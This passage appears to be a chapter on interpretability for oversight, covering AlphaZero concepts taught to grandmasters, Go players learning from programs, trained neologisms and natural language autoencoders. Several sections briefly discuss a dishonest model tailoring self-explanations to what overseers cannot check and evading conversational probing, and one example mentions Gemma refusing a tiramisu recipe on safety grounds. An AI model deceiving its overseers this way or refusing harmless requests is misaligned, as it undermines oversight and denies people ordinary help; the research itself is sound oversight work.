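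The AlphaZero layers that Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 numbers each. If the lines are ten moves long, one starting position provides only a few dozen comparisons. With so many weights and so few conditions, some vector will almost always fit. That vector may describe a quirk of the position, and Schut and colleagues say that many of their vectors did not generalise or represented known ideas. Using several worse lines for each position helps because it adds conditions, but the method relies mainly on two filters to remove such vectors.

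### Can another player learn it?

The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. Schut and colleagues look for prototypes, which are other positions where the same $v$ separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. They then need a student that can play chess but hasn't learned the concept, so they use the latest version from partway through AlphaZero's training that picks the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

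The student trains on some of the prototypes until its move probabilities resemble the finished program's, and is then tested on prototypes it hasn't seen. If it now agrees with the finished program more often, it has learned something that carries over to new positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students reached a level that self-play would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach.

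Students might improve from any training by a stronger teacher, so Schut and colleagues also trained some on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less than those trained on a concept. However, the students trained on a concept also got better at random positions, so they learned something more general than the concept.

This step removed 97.6% of the candidates, so the concepts that reached the grandmasters were unusually teachable, and teaching them successfully is only weak evidence about the rest. The student was also a weaker version of the same network, which probably makes it easier to teach than a person.

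### Is it missing from human play?

The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared how many independent directions the activations covered, using 17,184 positions. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The differences are only about 5% and 3%, but they suggested that these two layers might hold ideas absent from human games, so the researchers searched for concepts there.

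For each concept, they then asked which set of games could better rebuild its vector. The novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i h_i \Big\rVert^2 \; - \; \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i a_i \Big\rVert^2$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_k$ are directions from the human games, $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the best-fitting amounts of each. If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the score is 0.08. A concept passes only if its score is positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so out of 10,000 candidates about 175 would survive both filters.

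The score shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but not that people lack the concept. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely play it because it is risky or tiring. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since almost any complex chess idea is related to a known one. They chose a measure that a computer can apply because they had no written description of the concepts to compare with the chess literature.

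The researchers also searched for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because ideas that separate two such strong programs are unlikely to be elementary. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other.

### Four grandmasters

All four participants were current or former world champions, ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they attempted four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move, so a different good move would have counted as a failure.

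| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published gain for the fourth player is 6 points, which would be right if the last score were out of 16.)

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But with eight rises, two falls and 11 extra puzzles in total, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is probably still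 more than luck.

### A bishop that takes the long way round

One of the concepts comes with two worked puzzles. In the first, the grandmaster moves a bishop to a sensible square near the centre, as chess books recommend. AlphaZero moves it two squares further, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose.

Each side has now made one extra move, and the position is exactly what it would have been after the grandmaster's move, except that one black pawn has advanced by a square. Black's king is about to take shelter behind that pawn. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight, worth 6 together. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn's advance has left Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on its old square, the same sacrifice would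 lose the game.

The second puzzle starts with a queen move that seems to do little. One of its purposes is to prepare a pawn sacrifice several moves later, beside White's own king, where players are taught not to advance their pawns. The sacrifice opens up the position at a bad time for Black.

Schut and colleagues suggest that the two examples share the concept of exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving where the pieces stand. This explanation is vague in the sense used here, because it is true of many good chess moves. The researchers acknowledge that the link between the examples may not be clear and that their words may not capture the concept's depth. They roughly label another concept "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify.

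They also tried to explain the concept by relating it to known ones. A graph linked it to space (how much of the board a side controls) and to recapturing material. These links narrow down the concept a little, but a player who knew only that it involved space and recapture would not find the bishop move.

The grandmaster who studied this concept at first missed both ideas and solved none of its four puzzles. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the player solved two of four new puzzles. So the examples may have taught something that the researchers' description leaves out.

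### A concept, a style or practice

The grandmasters could have learned at least three different things. They could have learned each concept well enough to know when it applied, picked up a rough sense of AlphaZero's style, or just become familiar with the task and the kind of answer it required.

A general feel for AlphaZero's style would explain much of the result. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A grandmaster who learned only this would start looking for quiet moves and odd sacrifices, and would find more of AlphaZero's moves in puzzles on many concepts.

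The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because the concept applied to every puzzle in the last phase. There were no similar-looking positions that called for the ordinary move. Someone who always provoked the pawn would get the bishop puzzle right, and the test wouldn't show whether they would also provoke it when doing so is pointless. A detection test has the same gap if it lacks well-chosen passages where the feature is inactive.

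The grandmasters also had no control group. Some of the student networks trained on random positions and so served as a control in effect, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves on unrelated concepts and then took the same final test. Schut and colleagues accept that the improvement may come partly from priming, meaning that the second phase made the players more inclined to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. They reply that elite players look for non-obvious ideas all the time and so have less to gain from priming. This is reasonable, but the second phase also showed the players what kind of answer would count as correct, which could help even a world champion.

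The researchers justify the small number of players by saying that only people at the frontier of human chess could be expected to learn these concepts, that such people have little time, and that the study is a proof of concept. They gave each player different concepts so that they could test more of them, since nobody could tell in advance which ones people could learn. As a result, we can't tell whether a low score means that the concept is hard or that the particular player struggled with it. They split the puzzles between the phases at random, with only four per concept in each phase, so one unusually easy puzzle shifts the score by 25 percentage points.

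The players' comments are consistent with having only partly learned the concepts. They called the ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and one described an idea as hard to spot even after seeing the solution. Someone who understood a concept well would presumably find it easier to spot.

The choice of grandmasters as students is the part of the study that matters most for oversight. Grandmasters have decades of experience and can quickly recognize which features of a position are routine. A club player would have trouble telling what was unusual about the bishop puzzle. Schut and colleagues expect that other groups may need a different kind of teaching. Their result is encouraging about experts who are slightly behind a model, but much less informative about overseers who are far behind.

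A better experiment would be fairly easy to design, though it might be hard to staff. Half of the final puzzles could come from concepts the player hadn't studied, and some could be near misses, where a studied concept seems to apply but the natural move is best. A player who had learned the specific concepts would improve on puzzles that use them without making more errors on the near misses. There seems to be no published replication of the study of any kind. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) built on the method in the study's preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and trained sparse autoencoders to find features that differ between good and bad lines. This is a new way to find concepts, but it doesn't test whether people can learn them.

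### Could words have done the job?

Two studies from 2026 tested verbal explanations in chess, though neither drew its explanations from inside a network. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) included the near misses that the grandmaster study lacked. Eight language models had to explain why Stockfish, a leading chess program, prefers one move to another. They had to answer with motifs, which are properties that a position either has or lacks. Each motif was written as a short program so that a computer could check it.

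Press and Golubev showed each model four positions that follow from the better move and four that follow from a worse one. They then tested its motifs on 24 new positions. Eight followed from the better move and kept the advantage, eight followed from the worse move, and eight were "nearby negatives", which follow the good line until a later mistake loses the advantage. A motif's score is the lowest of its success rates on the three groups.

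When asked directly, the models had average scores between 0.03 and 0.17. One motif from Anthropic's Fable 5 checked only that each side's queen stood on a particular square. It scored zero because it matched every nearby negative as well as all the examples. The averages rose to between 0.17 and 0.30 when Press and Golubev first had each model collect general motifs, keeping those that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones.

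Even 0.30 is low, since a rule that tossed a coin for each position would average about 0.35 on this measure. Real motifs can score below that because boards from the same game look alike, so a motif tends to match all of them or none. Still, a reader who relied on a typical one of these explanations could not reliably tell a good position from a similar bad one.

Strong players had trouble noticing this. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations without seeing the scores, and picked the higher-scoring one in 61% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval is 50% to 72%, so they may have done no better than guessing. On the questions where they all agreed, they picked the higher-scoring one 78% of the time, though with an even wider interval. An explanation that sounds right to a chess master may therefore fail on the next position.

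Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had more success with words, because their descriptions told the reader what to do. They gave 30 university students puzzles from a chess manual. Some puzzles came with the manual's solution, some with a description that the language model o3 wrote from a chess engine's analysis, and some with no help. The opponent's replies were chosen to expose the student's mistakes, and the score was the chance of winning from the final position.

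| Help | Students' score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.437 |
| Description by o3 | 0.513 |
| Solution from the manual | 0.531 |
| Best possible play | 0.722 |

The manual's solutions closed about a third of the gap to perfect play, and o3's descriptions closed about a quarter. The weakest group of students gained roughly as much from the manual as the middle group, so this kind of explanation can help people well below grandmaster level.

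But each description covered a single puzzle. On a different set of puzzles, Cui and colleagues gave language models only the names of the relevant general concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety". o3's score fell from 0.622 to 0.611, while a weaker model's rose from 0.195 to 0.320. With the engine's planned moves, o3 scored 0.851. Cui and colleagues conclude that concepts can serve as hints but are often too abstract to act on. An overseer would face the same trade-off between a general description that covers many cases without settling any of them and a specific one that settles a single case.

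The study also found that students did slightly better with the human-written solutions, while o3 did slightly better with the machine-written ones. These small differences are another reason not to use a language model instead of a person to judge whether an explanation works.

### What happened to human Go players

The evidence from Go covers far more people. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, playing one move that its team thought a person would choose about once in 10,000 times. Strong Go programs became widely available over the following year or so, and professionals began to study with them. They learned from the programs' moves and evaluations, without anyone extracting concepts or describing features for them.

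Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong Go program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply.

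Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, and their new moves got better. Before the strong programs arrived, a move that departed from known sequences was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had just memorised the programs' moves. Move quality rose even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games are already unlike any earlier game by move 21, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would not help. These tests aren't conclusive, since a move that isn't the program's first choice may be an imitation of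 its second. Together they make pure memorisation unlikely, and the players seem to have learned something general enough to use in positions they had never seen.

A comparison over time can't prove that the programs caused the change. The best evidence that they did comes from an earlier natural experiment in Go, summarised in *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The paper also cites other research in which younger Go players gained considerably more than older ones.

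Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, is more sceptical about how deep the change went. Across 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, strong programs changed how people open the game only modestly and briefly. This is compatible with the finding by Shin and colleagues, because Beheim concentrates on the first two moves and they look at the first 60. People could keep starting games in familiar ways and still play the next 50 moves better. But Beheim's result is evidence against the idea that the programs completely overturned human understanding of Go.

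One plausible reading of when professional Go players improved is that they learned less from watching a stronger player's moves than from trying their own and seeing how the program responded. AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol were available to study from March 2016, but according to research cited in *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of play stayed roughly stable until early 2017, when a free program came out that players could run themselves. The quality of play then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, though other things changed in that period too. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could only look at fixed lines, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting future participants play their preferred moves against the program to find out why it rejects them.

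## Inventing words for concepts that people lack

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts never got names for them, and the labels the researchers tried were vague. Been Kim, who worked on that study, thinks the shortage of words is a general problem. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models divide up the world differently, so anyone who describes a model in existing words will keep getting it slightly wrong. They propose inventing words, called neologisms, for a model's concepts and for human concepts that the model needs to learn.

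### A word of the right size

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that successful words fall between the very specific and the very general, with some more precise ("doomscroll") and some vaguer ("vibe"). A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be precise but rarely useful, while "thing" applies everywhere and conveys almost nothing. For the contracts discussed earlier, "law" is too general and a word for one clause in one contract is too specific, but "liability cap" fits many contracts and still excludes most clauses.

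They see the same trade-off in the study of models. A complete record of a network's calculations is exact but too detailed to reuse. The fact that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is interesting, but it gives people too little information to control or trust the program.

A new word also avoids some false confidence. When OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in 2017, the name suggested that the neuron represented sentiment as humans understand it. A made-up name would have reminded them that the two might differ in ways nobody had examined. Likewise, an overseer may expect an SAE entry named "deception" to catch every kind of deception, and a made-up name would at least not create that expectation.

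Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept the objection that existing language can already describe anything, but reply that the description may be long and cumbersome. With the word "house", we don't have to define a house at every mention, and we can combine the word with others, as in "houseboat". A word can also convey more than its definition to a reader who has met it often. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) tested language models on XOR, a logic operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. The models did better when the prompt named the operation than when it described it. Naming XNOR, a rarer operation, gave no such benefit.

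This makes the claim more modest than the paper's title. If every concept can be described in existing words, a new word saves time only after people have learned what it means. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and that a new word works best for a concept just beyond what the learner knows.

### Training a word into a model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers added a new token and copied its initial embedding from an unrelated word, such as "single" or "accurate". They then froze the rest of the model, so training could change only the new embedding.

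The training examples define the word. To teach a word for concise answers, the researchers took a question such as "How do I get promoted?" and added a request for an answer of the new kind. They paired it with a concise answer, $y_c$, and one of Gemma's usual answers, $y_r$. Let $\Delta(y)$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$. The loss is then

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_c)\big)$$

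where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant. (The paper prints one sign differently, apparently by mistake.) The first term falls when the concise answer gains more than the usual one. The second falls when the concise answer becomes more likely outright, so training can't succeed just by making the usual answer less likely. Whenever the new word is absent from a prompt, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

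After training, the researchers asked Gemma what the word meant. In one version they asked for synonyms, and in another they asked twelve questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one instruction. They then tested each definition with what they call plug-in evaluation, which puts the definition in the prompt in place of the word. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples that the definition closes. Usual answers averaged 787 words and the concise training examples 90, so a definition that brought the average down to about 439 words would score 50%.

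| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Concise answers | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
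| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, even though nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. But this is weak evidence that the definitions would help a person.

One reason is that Gemini was given Gemma's replies as well as its descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini used the replies to define the "like" word. Gemma gave synonyms such as "solitary" and "lone", but its replies were full of "like", and Gemini's definition includes using "like" as a filler. Anyone reading the replies could have noticed that habit, whether or not Gemma's descriptions of the word were accurate.

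A definition can also do well on this test by producing the right score, even if it describes something else. The "wrong answers" word came from examples of factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. Its definition tells the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters, among other odd instructions. The definition scored 127%, better than the training examples, because gibberish is certainly not a correct answer. A person who relied on it would expect gibberish and might overlook a fluent, plausible error, which is the kind an overseer most needs to catch.

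### Words with a different meaning for models

In an early, informal test, Gemma's explanation of the new word for "one-sentence answers" included a made-up etymology, Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and the synonym "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Not every odd word has this effect, since asking for "a record answer" changed nothing.

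Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Another is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering. Hewitt adds in a later summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, that "lack" reproduced the new word's terse tone better than a plain request for a single sentence did. The best description for a model can therefore be a poor one for a person, and a test with a model as the reader would favour that description.

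Some of these synonyms may simply reflect the existing word that each new word started as a copy of. The flattery and "like" words both started as copies of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for them include "unique" and "solitary". The "concise answers" word started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms include "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for "an accurate answer" closes 27% of the gap without any training, so much of the 36% that "exact" closes may not come from the new word's training.

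### Recognising a concept without being able to define it

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method on another small model, Mistral 7B. The model produced sensible synonyms for the new words, such as "succinct" for one meaning short answers and "childlike" for one meaning answers suited to schoolchildren. It also produced "poornessily", which may have been a failed attempt to write the new word. Plain English instructions worked about as well as the new word for short answers and better for child-friendly ones, where they closed 86% of the gap and the new word closed 69%. When both new words were in the prompt, the child-friendly score dropped to 23%, so they didn't combine as easily as ordinary words do. Berthon and colleagues had more success combining new words that they had trained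 separately, each for a different skill.

The most informative later test comes from *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), which has a different aim. It tries to tie harmful behaviour to a word that users can't type, and then delete the word. Africa and Holmes first checked whether a model could use a new word to recognise its concept in unfamiliar answers. Words trained only on requests for the new kind of answer, as in the original method, failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and loss. Evidently a word can steer a model even if the model can't reliably use it to recognise the concept. When the training also included questions, such as whether an answer contains the concept or which of two answers contains more of it, the words passed in 17 of 18 runs.

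Africa and Holmes then trained words this way in three larger models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters. One word stood for dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models were 93% to 100% accurate at recognising this advice and at comparing answers, but they defined the word poorly. They were each asked for a one-word definition 90 times. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", which it gave 24 times, compared with 10 times in total for "risky", "careless" and "negligence". Gemma's most common answer was "understand". OLMo's two most common were "entity" and "object", which are close to "thing", the word whose embedding the researchers had copied for the new one. Defining a concept in one word is hard, and longer answers might have been better.

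This suggests that an overseer could make better use of such a word by asking the model whether the word applies to a series of examples, including some that differ in a single detail, and working out the concept from the replies.

### A model that adapts to its student

A fixed definition can't be adjusted to what each reader knows. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should teach people about itself through a conversation over several turns, working out what each person understands and adapting its explanations accordingly. Their example is an imagined version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a chess player understands sacrifices but has trouble with quieter positional play, then introduce a new concept through puzzles chosen for that player, who could ask questions about them.

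Conversation could fix a weakness of one-off explanations. According to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a model's explanation can help people predict the model's next answer if the explanation includes a criterion that the model applies again, but it may not help if the next question changes a condition that the explanation didn't cover. In a conversation, the person could ask about that condition.

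Kim and colleagues concede that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete explanation, and that it may miss important behaviours of a model that is trying to mislead. They say agentic interpretability may not be the right tool if a model doesn't cooperate or deceives people successfully. For high-stakes uses such as checking for deception or hidden goals, they think methods that inspect the model's internals may fit better. They also accept that even a cooperative model often doesn't know why it behaves as it does, which fits what Africa and Holmes later found.

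Those high-stakes uses are a large part of an overseer's job. A good tutor also knows what the student can't check. That knowledge would help an honest model explain itself, but a dishonest one could use it to tell people what they would believe anyway. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while changing its internals, so that researchers can compare its explanations with what they see happen. This might expose a lie, but they report no experiment testing it.

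### Whether people have learned such a word

No published study seems to have shown people learning a word trained this way and using it correctly on new cases. Kim and colleagues describe a suitable test, in which the learner sees a new example, predicts whether the concept applies, and compares the prediction with the model's answer. But some newer work has shifted from human readers to AI ones. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses language models to judge whether other models are interpretable, and leaves how well this carries over to people for future studies.

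Most of the concepts were also ones that people already have. The researchers produced the seven sets of examples with English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim came closer to an unfamiliar concept when they trained a word to mean a good answer by Gemma's own standards, using the answers that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. When they asked for "extremely good" answers in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. One of the latter was a refusal to provide a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. A reader could learn that Gemma scores refusals low, but the ordinary word "good" might have shown the same thing, and the researchers didn't report a comparison.

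Hewitt and colleagues trained another word on answers that a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability, a property few people could judge intuitively. With the word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when given five examples in the prompt instead. But they tested definitions only for the seven familiar concepts.

People have learned machine-made definitions of other kinds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply a program's logical definition of it to new cases. In *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025), people read descriptions of the questions that a question-answering system could handle. For 16 of 20 questions, the majority correctly judged whether the system would answer,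 though many individuals may have been wrong. These results support careful definitions more than new words, and they don't show that every definition helps. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tests whether people do better on new cases after a machine's explanation than after studying examples alone, and concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to teach people the strategy in the study.

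Research on slang offers a more demanding test. Rudinger, Ki and colleagues (2026) had 234 non-native speakers learn new English words with AI help, write messages using them, and judge whether the words were appropriate in other texts. Native speakers rated the messages. If a word named a model's concept, the model would be its only native speaker, so the test would work only if the model judged the word's use honestly.

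## Translating activations into ordinary language

People have to learn an invented word before they can use it. A description in ordinary English avoids that problem, and since May 2026 researchers have been able to produce one for any activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models trained so that one describes an activation in words and the other tries to recover the activation from those words alone.

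An NLA explanation covers a whole activation at a single token, whereas the descriptions of SAE entries and neurons each cover one feature across many texts. NLA explanations therefore don't give a general feature its own label. The feature appears, if at all, as a phrase that recurs in the explanations of many activations.

### Two models and a round trip

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes an explanation of four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the explanation and outputs a vector. Training tries to make that vector match the original activation by minimising

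$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is an explanation from the verbaliser, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a large amount of text. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. Nobody has to label anything, but nothing in the loss requires the explanation to be true, or even readable.

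A fresh copy of the model hasn't been trained to read an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by cutting off passages of text at random points and having Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would probably be thinking about at each cut. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. An NLA thus starts out imitating one model's guesses about another's thoughts, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

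Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser to write explanations that lead to better reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the same explanations. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far from how it wrote initially.

The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

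Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The summaries alone reach about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of training adds roughly the same amount to the FVE, so progress slows down.

An FVE of 0.7 means that 30% of the variance is missing, but it doesn't show which 30%. A fact that matters to an overseer may account for very little variance. The loss can also fail to reward an explanation that is true and informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that rules out up and down is informative, but left and right average out to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's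 best guess stays the same and the loss doesn't improve. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up, so that ruling out up and down does help. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while producing fewer unsupported claims and writing faults than ordinary training.

### Themes and details

The main weakness of NLAs is confabulation: they make fluent statements that are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split its explanations into claims, sorted them by specificity, and checked them against the text.

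Across the texts, claims about themes were right more often than claims about specific details. The broadest kind of claim gives a passage's theme, such as the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. A narrower kind names someone or something in it, such as a historical figure called Jungjong, and the narrowest gives details such as supposed quotations.

The false claims were usually still related to the text. For the Korean passage, the NLA's output wrongly included a mention of the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the Joseon dynasty's official annals. A well-informed person who was told only the passage's theme would make the same guess. A reader who knows nothing about Korean history would have no reason to doubt it.

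The theme is the most reliable part of the text, but it fits every other passage about Joseon records, so it doesn't give this passage a distinct explanation. The name and the quotation would separate this passage from the others, but they are the parts most likely to be invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA explanations for their themes and not trusting individual claims.

Lek and colleagues measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One language model, given only the explanations, answered questions about a text, such as its topic or tense, and picked its true continuation from ten options. A judge with access to the text checked the claims in the explanations.

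| Model | Questions about the text | True continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can be very useful for picking out a text even if more than three quarters of its claims have no support in that text. For example, one source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly says that the text is about someone's real name, but it gives the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

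The last column probably makes NLAs look worse than they are, because a model can represent things its text doesn't state. A claim about what the model expects next could be true of the activation even if the text doesn't support it, although three different real names can't all be right.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved. The explanations also became more informative about the particular text, so training seems to add both true and false details.

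Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims by penalising them, with a language model as the judge. When they applied the penalty throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the explanations became vaguer. For example, one source text announces a Korean language event at which the winner gets Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The penalised one described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is correct but too general to identify the university.

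Applying the penalty only in a short final phase worked better. It made claims substantially more accurate, while a judge's vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Bazzani and Mossing combined this with other changes, such as giving activations from many layers to the verbaliser, instead of from just one.

Some of the missing details may never have been in the activation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained simple classifiers on the activations themselves and found that they recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general gist. If the activation at one token contains "Korean event at a university" but not "Cornell", a faithful explanation can't name the university, and the verbaliser is wrong to name one anyway.

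NLA explanations generally agree with the SAE features active on the same token, but their claims are often more specific than those features. SAE features can therefore confirm that an activation relates to Korean history more easily than they can confirm that it relates to Jungjong in particular. They mostly support the broader claims in an explanation, which were already the most trustworthy.

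The two methods can also work together. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the directions of SAE features to a verbaliser as if they were activations, and got passable descriptions of some of them. They say they have no idea why this sometimes works. When they tried the reverse, using the reconstructor to turn a feature's existing description into a vector, the vector almost never resembled the feature's direction.

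### Two checks on a single claim

A reader can catch an invented university by looking at the original text. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to verify because there is nothing to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose two checks that might also work for such claims, though they tested both on claims about the text.

One check is whether claims recur across tokens. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. True claims recurred more often than false ones. But ten explanations from one verbaliser aren't independent evidence. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, so a guess such as "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" may well recur at the next token. Themes probably also recur more than details do, in which case the check mostly supports claims about themes,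 which needed checking least.

The other check is to delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones. However, deleting a false claim relevant to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if a wrong Korean title still helps the reconstructor find the right region. The differences were noisy within individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

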